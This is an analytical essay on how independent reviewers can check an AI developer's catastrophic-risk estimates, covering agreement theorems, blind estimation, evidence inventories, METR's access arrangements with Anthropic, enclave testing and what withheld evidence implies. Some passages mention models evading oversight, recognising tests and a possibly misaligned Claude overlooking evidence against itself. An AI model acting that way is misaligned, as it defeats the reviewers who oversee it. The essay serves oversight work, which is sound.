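Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the monitoring is down in states 1 and 4. The developer can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the reviewer can tell only whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}. If the true state is 1, each puts the probability that the monitoring is down at 1/2. Each would give the same estimate in every other state, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement, and the exchange ends at once. Yet if they pooled their evidence, they would know that the monitoring is down. The structure of this example is Liang's.

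Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. For almost any prior, one exchange brings both sides to the figure they would have reached by pooling their evidence, because a slightly uneven prior makes each group produce a slightly different figure. If the four states had probabilities of 25.1%, 24.9%, 25% and 25%, the developer would announce 50.2% when running A and 50% when running B. The reviewer could tell from the announced figure which system was in use, and would then know that the monitoring was down.

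This relies on the parties giving exact figures. If they round to the nearest whole percentage, everyone returns to 50% and the evidence stays hidden. A developer that publishes "very low" is rounding much more coarsely. So a reviewer whose estimate matches the developer's still has reason to ask for the evidence.

### How long an exchange has to be

A developer's files could distinguish millions of groups, so a limit based on the number of groups has little practical use. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves a limit that does not depend on the amount of evidence. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their figures, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ under that prior.

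Aaronson explains this by treating each side's estimate as a random walk between 0 and 1. While the two estimates differ by more than ε, each step is about ε in size, and such a walk usually reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps. The proof uses the average of the squared estimate. Each message raises this average by more than δε² until the two sides agree, and the average can't exceed 1.

Two people need at most 1,000 messages to agree to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, but estimates of 0.1% and 2% are already that close. Agreeing to within 0.1 points raises the maximum to 10 million messages. The same proof gives a smaller maximum for a rare event, because the average squared estimate can't exceed the event's prior probability. A shared prior of 2% reduces the 10 million to 200,000, which is still far too many for a meeting. These are maximums, though, and a real exchange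 might need only a few rounds.

In another version of the procedure, both sides imagine an onlooker who hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence. Each side then says only whether its own figure is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's, so a developer that is reluctant to state a probability could still take part. This version raises the limit by a constant factor but doesn't change how the limit depends on ε and δ.

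The calculations are a bigger obstacle, since each party has to work out how the other would have answered in every possible state. Aaronson devised a way for people with limited computing power to imitate these calculations, but described it as not yet practical. Aaronson still concluded that the length of the conversation does not explain why honest people disagree, and that attention should return to where their priors come from.

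### Testing whether the figures move

The simplest test is an exchange of estimates. The reviewer first writes down a blind estimate, made before it sees the developer's figure or private evidence. Both sides then reveal their figures at the same time, revise them and reveal them again, for a number of rounds agreed in advance. They should give exact figures, such as 0.13% rather than "about 0.1%", because small differences can carry information.

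If the developer and reviewer share a prior and trust each other, at least one estimate should move, usually soon, but it need not be the developer's. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes conversations in which an expert never changes position while the other person's opinion moves around until it matches the expert's. This is rational if the expert already knows everything relevant that the other person knows. A developer that never changes its estimate is in effect claiming to be this kind of expert. The reviewer can check that claim by considering whether it has any relevant information the developer lacks, such as results from the reviewer's own tests.

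Even if neither figure moves, the two people may still be rational and share a prior. The 2023 paper shows that any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation between two people with a common prior, as long as nobody claims to be certain. For example, two people might each say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. The construction adds states in which one of them would already have been certain. Each repetition of 1/4 rules out a few of those states and reveals nothing else.

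Such priors are very special, however. For almost any prior, exact figures converge in one step, so a long standoff is much less probable between honest people with a common prior than between people without one. A long standoff is therefore evidence against the assumptions, but nobody knows how to calculate the likelihood ratio.

Ordinary human error can also keep estimates apart. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), participants kept disagreeing even after they had enough information to agree. They gave too little weight to information that reached them through other people's actions, but not to information the experimenters showed them directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute this to excessive doubt about other people's decision-making skill. A reviewer who doesn't change their estimate on hearing the developer's "0.1%" may be making the same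 mistake, and might change it on seeing the test results.

### Testing whether the disagreement is predictable

Exchanges may never settle if new evidence keeps arriving, as it would during the review of a model in use. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a result that holds even then. If A and B have a common prior, A cannot at any point in the conversation tell B whether B's later estimate will be higher or lower than A's current one.

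In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. She should then expect his next estimate to average 90%, rather than move only to 10% or 15% out of politeness. He might have evidence that takes him to 85% or 95%, but if she could predict which, she should already have changed her own estimate.

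The reviewer can apply this by announcing its 2% and then forecasting the developer's next figure. If the forecast averages 2%, there is no foreseeable disagreement. If the reviewer expects the developer to repeat 0.1% regardless, the two lack a common prior, or the reviewer doubts that the developer will answer honestly or take the reviewer's figure properly into account. The announcement has to come first because a reviewer with a secret incident report can reasonably expect an uninformed developer to give a lower figure. That expectation should disappear once the developer has heard the reviewer's figure and had a chance to respond.

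Counting how often the developer's estimate is lower than the reviewer's can mislead when the risks are small. Suppose the reviewer's estimate is 2%, and the developer will reply with either 0.1% or 10%, depending on what is in its files. For the developer's replies to average 2%, about 81% of them must be 0.1%, so an honest developer would be lower in about four reviews out of five. It would have a 12% chance of being lower ten times in a row, for ten unrelated models, and about a 1.4% chance of being lower twenty times in a row.

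If the bad reply were 50% instead of 10%, it would have to be rarer, and an honest developer's estimate would be lower than the reviewer's 96% of the time. The probability of twenty lower replies in a row would then be 46%. The reviewer therefore needs to compare averages rather than count lower replies, and a few reviews won't be enough. The two can get more cases by also exchanging figures for the parts of each argument, such as the chance that a dangerous model would pass a particular test.

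People routinely fail this test. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) describes John and Mary, who have both seen a car drive away. John says it is six years old and Mary says three. In practice, Mary can predict that John's next estimate will probably be above three, and the same thing happens in laboratory experiments. A developer whose estimate is predictably lower than the reviewer's may be biased by its incentives, or it may just be as stubborn as everyone else. The test applies to both sides, so if the developer can predict that the reviewer will always give a higher figure, the reviewer could be the one at fault.

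### Asking who errs more and where the priors came from

Real people are not perfect Bayesians, and the developer and the reviewer may each think the other reasons badly. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson, 2003) studies people who would like to reason perfectly from a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates satisfy some simple consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also knowingly disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This average is taken over all possible states, so it is the same whichever state is true, and private evidence about the world has no bearing on it.

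The reviewer can ask both sides how large each side's errors tend to be and in which direction. A developer that still estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe after hearing the reviewer's estimate of 2% should answer that reviewers overestimate such risks or that its own estimates are more accurate. If both sides say that neither is more error-prone, they have no good reason to keep disagreeing and should go back to exchanging estimates. If each says the other is more error-prone, more test results are unlikely to settle the disagreement, and they would do better to examine past errors.

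Each side will probably blame the other for the disagreement. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreement comes from people favouring their own judgement in a way they would criticise in anyone else. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. The answers to the reviewer's question may therefore show what the two sides disagree about without showing who is right.

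Cowen and Hanson compare a person with biased impressions to a corporation that has many irrational employees but a truth-seeking chief executive. The executive treats what the employees say as data, corrects for their biases, and shouldn't knowingly disagree with another company run in the same way. The executive who signs an AI developer's risk report could likewise treat estimates from the teams that built the model and want it released as data, and correct them for bias.

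If the two sides attribute their remaining disagreement to different priors, the reviewer can ask where those priors came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Hanson proposes that a rational person's prior should match what they would believe if they started out uncertain about which prior each person would receive, and then found out. Under this condition, neither astronomer can believe that, regardless of the universe's size, they were equally likely to have received each other's priors. Each must think that their own prior tracks the truth in a way the other's does not, even though ordinary causes of differences between people, such as genes, don't give one person's prior that advantage.

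In an AI review, one could ask a member of the developer's risk team whether they would have started from 2% if the reviewer had hired them instead. If they would, and if their choice of employer had nothing to do with how dangerous the model is, then by Hanson's condition their low prior can't justify the gap. If they reply that years of working with these models led them to expect good behaviour, they are citing evidence they can show the reviewer.

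Hanson's condition is open to question because it doesn't require people to agree about which processes produce reliable priors. A dispute about the origins of priors could therefore be as hard to resolve as the one it replaces. Any view about which processes are reliable also depends on a prior, and justifying each prior by another can't go on forever.

### Objections to the assumptions

Morris (1995) asked why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, since Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. Morris also argued that the common prior assumption must leave out something important, because people who seem rational often disagree publicly, which would be impossible if they all had common priors.

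The economist John Harsanyi held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In 1976, Aumann accepted that widespread disagreement might count as evidence against that view, but he didn't find it conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. This explanation fits an AI developer, whose reviewer has an obvious reason to suspect bias. Even if Morris is right, a personal prior is a weak basis for a figure meant to reassure the public, since the people who would suffer the catastrophe may not share that prior.

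Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, accepts common priors but challenges the proof's other assumptions. Aumann's argument requires the parties to have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that each of them updates by Bayes' rule, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman weakens each of these requirements and constructs cases in which two people knowingly disagree even though they share a prior and reason correctly from true evidence. People usually argue for common priors by saying that rational people with the same evidence should reach the same beliefs, but this gives no reason to think that people also know all these things about each other.

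A developer and a reviewer could easily be in this position. The reviewer might not be able to rule out that a logging fault led the developer to count failed tests as passes, and the developer might be unsure what prior the reviewer started from. Pawlowitsch and colleagues' bound doesn't cover doubts about the other side's prior, because their model assumes everyone has the same prior. The two sides can reduce some of these doubts by writing down their priors before the exchange and showing how they calculated each revision.

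Some errors in handling information still leave lasting disagreement impossible, and Geanakoplos (1989) identified which kinds do. One example is noticing an alarm when it sounds but concluding nothing from silence. A risk team that responds to incidents but learns nothing from their absence makes this mistake, but the mistake alone would not allow it to agree to disagree with a reviewer.

Shared experience can fail to produce common priors, though people often defend common priors by saying that it eventually will. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two people with different priors who watch the same endless series of signals. Their beliefs eventually merge if both know how often each signal appears in each state of the world. But if they are even slightly unsure of these frequencies, they may disagree for ever, and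 may be almost certain from the start that they will.

The reason is that an endless series of signals reveals only how often each signal occurs, and people can disagree about what that frequency means. In the paper's example, inspectors find nuclear residue in a country. Residue at three sites is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests that the instruments are wrong. Similarly, after enough clean safety tests, both sides know precisely how often the model passes, but they may still disagree about how often a dangerous model would do as well. The developer and reviewer put it at 5% and 80%, and further tests of the same kind won't change either number.

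This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume different priors. Aaronson points out that people with a truly common prior would also share probabilities for every way of weighing the evidence. Whether disagreement lasts also depends on the kind of uncertainty. In a standard version of the model, it lasts when people give fairly substantial probability to frequencies far from the ones they expect, but not when that probability falls quickly, as in a normal distribution. If the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs are close for a long middle period. A developer and a reviewer will never have endless data, so they might be in that period, but they can't assume so if they already disagree by a factor of 16 about what a clean record means.

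### When a party may misreport

All these results assume that the parties report what they believe and trust each other to do so. Cowen and Hanson argue that a small chance of dishonesty allows only a proportionately small disagreement. This is true of the difference between two probabilities, but for a rare event, one estimate can be many times the other even when the difference is small.

In the earlier example, the developer's honest reply would be 0.1% with probability 81% and 10% otherwise. Suppose the reviewer starts at 2% and thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer would announce 0.1% whatever was in its files. On hearing 0.1%, the reviewer should move only to 0.33%, which is more than three times the developer's figure, though less than a quarter of a percentage point above it. If the reviewer puts that chance at 50%, it should move only to about 1.2%. If the developer is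 in fact honest and already knows everything the reviewer knows, it will stay at 0.1%, so the gap will remain even though the two share a prior and both reason correctly.

A standoff may therefore come from the developer's dishonesty or from the reviewer's suspicion of it, and the announcements alone won't show which. A successful exchange doesn't prove honesty either. A developer that believes the risk is 0.5% could open with 0.1% and then pretend to concede by moving to 0.2%, so that its figure appears to respond to the reviewer's. It could pass the predictability test by occasionally announcing an alarming figure for a model it never meant to sell. It could also report its figure truthfully while withholding evidence from the reviewer, which none of these tests would detect. Asking for the reason behind each revision makes a false concession harder, because the developer must say what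 changed its mind and the reviewer can ask to see it.

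## How a reviewer can examine confidential evidence

A developer can't publish everything a reviewer would need to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The reviewer can still examine this material in a clean-room review, where they work in a controlled setting and can take out only agreed findings.

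Companies planning a merger have used a similar arrangement for years, called a "clean team". Each company needs to know what the other is worth, but competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other about prices and customers before a deal closes. The clean team, often made up of outside lawyers and consultants, reads the sensitive files and passes on only totals and conclusions. However, a clean team works for companies that want the deal, while an AI reviewer may have to tell the public something the developer would rather keep private.

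The reviewer first records its own estimate, then obtains a list of all the relevant evidence, examines the raw results, estimates again, and releases its findings under rules agreed at the start.

### Recording a blind estimate

People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if the number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. They spun a rigged wheel in front of volunteers and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

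Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it, giving different agents different asking prices in their information packs. Agents who saw a higher price gave higher valuations, though few mentioned the asking price as a factor. A reviewer who has read "0.1%" could similarly move their own estimate towards it without learning anything about the model.

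The blind estimate guards against this, but the reviewer has often already read the developer's public rating. In that case, a colleague who hasn't read it should make the estimate.

The reviewer should also write down which results would change its estimate, and by how much. Suppose the reviewer's estimate is 2% and it is about to see six months of the developer's monitoring logs. The table gives invented probabilities for what the logs might contain, and the new estimate for each result, calculated with Bayes' rule.

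| What the logs contain | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is dangerous | Reviewer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incidents | 90% | 30% | 0.68% |
| A few ambiguous incidents | 9% | 40% | 8.3% |
| A clear attempt to evade oversight | 1% | 30% | 38% |

The new estimates must average 2% when weighted by how likely the reviewer thinks each outcome is. Reviewers can use this to check a plan written by intuition. If the planned estimates were 0.68%, 4% and 10%, for example, they would average about 1.1%. A reviewer with that plan expects to be reassured before opening the files, and has either underrated the bad outcomes or overrated the good one.

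Writing the plan first also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Ambiguous incidents are easy to dismiss, especially for a reviewer who has spent weeks in friendly conversation with the people responsible for them.

Physicists have a related problem. In Richard Feynman's account, Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose only gradually to the right value because researchers looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's than when they were close.

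Many physicists now use blind analysis, which hides the answer until they have finished checking their work. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, the result depended on the frequency of a master clock. People outside the team set the clock slightly off its nominal frequency and kept the exact value secret. The team could make every correction and compare independent analyses, but couldn't calculate the final answer until it learned the frequency in 2021.

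Reviewers can score a developer's test transcripts without knowing which model produced them. An assistant removes the labels and mixes in transcripts from a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The reviewers decide what counts as misbehaviour and score every transcript before learning which model it came from. This keeps their expectations about the developer's model out of the scoring. It also measures how much of the known misbehaviour they catch, although models may have recognisable writing styles that let reviewers identify them.

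Blinding can't cover everything, since a reviewer may find something important that nobody planned to look for. The reviewer should report such findings but mark them as unplanned.

### Obtaining a full inventory

A developer could mislead a reviewer without falsifying anything, by showing only the tests that went well. The reviewer therefore needs an inventory of all the relevant evidence before choosing what to read. For the 2025 pilot review, METR grouped the public evidence under headings that would make a reasonable start:

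- evaluations of general capabilities and of particular threats
- an audit of the model's alignment
- trials on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw
- the behaviour of models already in use
- similarity to earlier models
- safeguards

Under each heading, the inventory should list every test the developer started, with the date, model version and outcome, and the reason if the developer abandoned the test. It should include failed tests even if the developer later fixed the problem, because a model that fails a test and then passes after more training may have become safer, or may have learned to pass the test without becoming safer.

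The reviewer can check the inventory against records the developer keeps for other purposes, such as logs of the jobs run on its computers. If the reviewer draws 60 evaluation jobs at random from those logs and finds them all in the inventory, then by the rule of three, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the logged evaluation jobs are missing from it. A crucial result could still be missing, so the reviewer should also ask staff individually which results worried them most.

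The scope of a review can shrink after it starts. METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed the change. An agreement could require the reviewer to publish every such change, so that the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether to embarrass its host.

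### Examining raw results and estimating again

Summaries lose information even when they are accurate. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could easily have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the overall figure was higher.

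For safety tests, the raw material includes complete transcripts, the scoring rules and the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The reviewer can rescore a random sample and search the reasoning for signs that the model identified the task as a possible test. The reviewer also needs the "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent that can carry out tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of this software. A better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a clean result with a poor harness may be weak evidence about the product customers use.

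After reading the evidence, each member of the review team should write down a new estimate before discussing it with the others, so that the most senior person's number doesn't anchor everyone else's. They then compare their estimates with the plan in the table, which gives 0.68% if the logs contained no serious incidents. A reviewer who now says 0.2% is 3.4 times lower than the plan and should explain why. There might be a good reason, such as an unexpectedly thorough monitoring system, or the reviewer might have been influenced by the developer's estimate of 0.1%.

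### Fixing the release rules in advance

Before either knows what the review will find, the developer and the reviewer should agree on what the reviewer can disclose. If they negotiate afterwards, the developer will know which sentences would hurt it. The agreement should define the kinds of information the developer can redact, name the person who decides whether a passage qualifies, and set a deadline for the decision. It should also guarantee that the reviewer can publish its estimates from before and after the review and say whether a redaction affected its conclusions.

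The rules also protect the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. Staff also learn not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because an outsider could work out by elimination which models they can access.

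Outsiders still can't check confidential evidence for themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so the public shouldn't have to rely on experts' opaque judgement. This is a good objection to reviews that release only a verdict. Publishing the reviewer's plan would partly answer it. The reviewer writes the plan before seeing any secrets, so it contains none, and outsiders can use it to check the reasoning.

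### Access arrangements in use

No published review has followed all of these steps, but developers have given METR progressively more access since 2025. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What METR saw | Who could redact | Who could veto | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reviews, October 2025 to March 2026 | Unredacted drafts, other internal material and answers to questions | Anthropic, in its public report | Some earlier agreements with companies required their approval of evaluation reports | METR commented on them |
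| Pilot with four developers, February to March 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information about capabilities, use and monitoring | Each company, for any nonpublic information about itself | No company could block the report, but each could withdraw | METR flagged those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Research-speed assessment, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic, for any nonpublic information | METR controlled its own conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
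| Employee-like access, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams use them | Anthropic, within preset categories | Nobody | What they are like and whether they are justified, without revealing the content |

In a document review, the reviewer reads confidential papers and asks the developer questions under a nondisclosure agreement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR received the unredacted text and other materials. Such a review exposes few secrets and takes little of the developer's time. But the reviewer mostly sees what the developer chose to write down, and can ask only about things it suspects exist.

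The pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by letting METR test each company's most capable internal models. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies decided which nonpublic information could appear in the public one. They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but did not have approval over it. In exchange, METR let any company withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced which redactions it contested.

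Anthropic gave METR deep access for the research-speed assessment but kept broad control over publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

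In October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement for six METR staff, who have company laptops and desks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

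These terms are the best so far for a reviewer trying to explain why its estimate differs from the developer's, because METR's staff can look for evidence that nobody thought to mention. They can also say publicly that a redaction is unjustified. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories that can be redacted, which is a weakness. An independent arbiter bound by the same confidentiality rules could decide this without putting the secrets at greater risk.

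Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties, and also disclosed that a member of the research-speed team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

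Money is less of a concern because METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. Disclosure and a second reader can reduce the influence of friendships and job offers. Neither helps if a company withdraws access, which it would be most tempted to do when the findings were bad. A fixed-term contract that the developer couldn't end early without a public explanation would partly solve this.

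### Technical means of sharing

Some technical methods would reduce how much a reviewer and a developer need to trust each other when the reviewer tests a model or analyses private records. One is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while working on it. The developer loads its model and the reviewer loads its secret test questions. The chip runs the model on the questions, releases only the score, and signs a statement identifying the software it ran. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the reviewer never gets a copy of the model.

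Suitable chips are on sale, including some of Nvidia's AI processors. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small, old model that is public. But in 2025 researchers extracted secrets from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine. In a risk review the developer often owns the machine, so the two sides would do better to use one in a neutral data centre.

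A reviewer can also write a program for the developer to run on its private logs, for example to count how often a monitoring system raised an alarm and nobody responded. The developer checks the program before running it, and the reviewer receives only the count. OpenMined has used software of this kind to let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, so this approach is further along than enclave testing of large models. It suits a reviewer with a precise question but is poor for exploring, because much of what matters in incident records turns up only when someone reads them.

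Cryptography can help establish which model produced a result. In the simplest version, the developer publishes a hash of the model, a short string of characters calculated from its file. Changing the file even slightly would change the hash, so the reviewer can later confirm that it has received the same file. The reviewer can also publish a hash of its blind estimate, to prove afterwards that it didn't change the number.

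A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced a particular answer, which a hash can't, and it lets the reviewer verify the calculation without seeing the model's parameters. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports that its system can prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The leading models are probably far larger, and a full set of safety tests involves many runs, so this is the least mature of the three methods for a risk review.

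All these methods can show that a given model produced a given score, but not that the test was good, that customers use the same model, or that the developer disclosed every test it ran. They help a reviewer examine raw results but add almost nothing to the inventory.

### Using Claude to check for omissions

Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal information and had it check the August 2026 risk report for important omissions. A model can read far more internal documents than a visiting team could, and the confidential information stays inside the company.

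The review had a clear conflict of interest because Anthropic trained the model that checked its work, and the report was partly about whether Claude models pursue aims of their own. A misaligned model would have a reason to overlook evidence against itself or a closely related model. Even an honest model might share Anthropic's assumptions about what is important.

A specific omission that Claude finds is still useful, because people can check it. An all-clear is harder to interpret. A reviewer could test its value by making 20 copies of the report, deleting a different important finding from each, and asking Claude what is missing. If Claude notices 15 of the deletions, it misses a serious omission about a quarter of the time, so an all-clear is at most four times as likely when the report is complete as when it has a serious omission. That assumes real omissions are as easy to spot as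 the planted ones and that Claude doesn't work harder because it recognises the test. The outside reviewer should write the instructions and receive the full output directly. If Anthropic allowed it, the reviewer could also run another company's model on the same files.

### Legal duties to show evidence

None of the main AI laws in California, New York or the European Union gives an independent reviewer such as METR a right to see a developer's confidential evidence. These laws mostly provide for disclosure to governments.

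California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

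The EU gives its regulator the broadest powers to examine confidential evidence. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. These powers took effect in August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office detailed reports on their riskiest models and to use independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if, for instance, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. So a reviewer's best route to compulsory access is probably to be appointed by the Commission.

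Elsewhere, access depends largely on the developer's consent. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's research-speed assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White also accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

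Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish the material was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. Anthropic's position is harder to defend against this second request because the company had already shown METR the same evidence in confidence, though each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. The company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

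## What to infer when evidence is withheld or selected

Even a reviewer with good access usually lacks some of the evidence, and the public sees less than the reviewer does. If a developer publishes only its good results, outsiders can learn something from the gaps, but how much depends on why the developer might have withheld the rest.

### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately worked out what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing about quality. In their models the seller can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever it shows them. If showing the evidence costs nothing and buyers know the seller has it, the seller can't gain by hiding anything.

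Suppose five AI developers have each run a test, and the results imply risks of 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 3% and 6%. Outsiders know these five values but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, outsiders will assign every developer the average, 2%. The three developers with results below 2% would look better if they published, so they do. Outsiders then know the remaining two results are 3% and 6%, so they assign both developers the average, 4.5%. The developer with 3% now publishes as well. The last developer can stay silent, but outsiders can work out that its result is 6%. Economists call this unravelling.

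Real audiences are less suspicious than these buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had volunteers play such a game in a laboratory. Players who received no report guessed, on average, that the hidden number was better than it was. A reviewer who does the calculation explicitly is less likely to make that mistake.

A reviewer initially puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 2%. A test gives a favourable result with probability 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. The developer runs the test and will publish only a favourable result. If it publishes, the reviewer's estimate falls to 0.64%. If it publishes nothing, the result must have been unfavourable, which has a probability of 0.05 for a safe model and 0.7 for a dangerous one. This likelihood ratio of 14 raises the reviewer's odds of danger from 1:49 to 14:49, a probability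 of about 22%.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that outsiders know the evidence exists. A developer can prove it has a result by showing it, but can't easily prove it has none.

Suppose each developer in the earlier example had a 50% chance of having run the test. Those that didn't run it have nothing to publish, and outsiders should still estimate their risk at 2%. If the developers with results of 3% and 6% also stay silent, the average risk among silent developers is about 2.7%. Both developers then look safer if they stay silent than if they publish, so the unravelling stops and the two worst results stay hidden.

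Confidentiality has the same effect if it would sometimes hide a good result too. If there is a 50% chance that confidentiality would have kept the result secret whatever it was, the probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 for a safe model and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 for a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so silence raises the reviewer's estimate from 2% to about 3.2%.

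| Chance that confidentiality would have hidden any result | Likelihood ratio of silence | Reviewer's 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 22% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 9.3% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 2.1% |

The first small doubt about why evidence was withheld lowers the reviewer's figure the most. A 10% chance of an innocent explanation more than halves it, so a developer with something to hide gains a lot from a plausible reason for secrecy.

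The percentage in the first column has to be the chance that the developer would hide a *favourable* result. A developer may have a confidentiality rule but waive it for good news. If it would waive the rule for half of its good results and none of its bad ones, a reviewer who would otherwise use the 50% row should use the 25% row. The developer's past behaviour is some guide, since a company that has published the same kind of result for its last nine models, all favourable, will struggle to argue that the tenth is too sensitive.

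### Selecting from many tests

Suppose a developer publishes three accurate, favourable results from independent tests like the one above. If it ran only those three tests, the reviewer's figure should fall from 2% to about 0.06%. If it also withheld one unfavourable result, the figure should be 0.9%, and if it withheld two, the figure should be 11%, even though the published evidence is the same in each case.

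Selection can be subtler than leaving out a test. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

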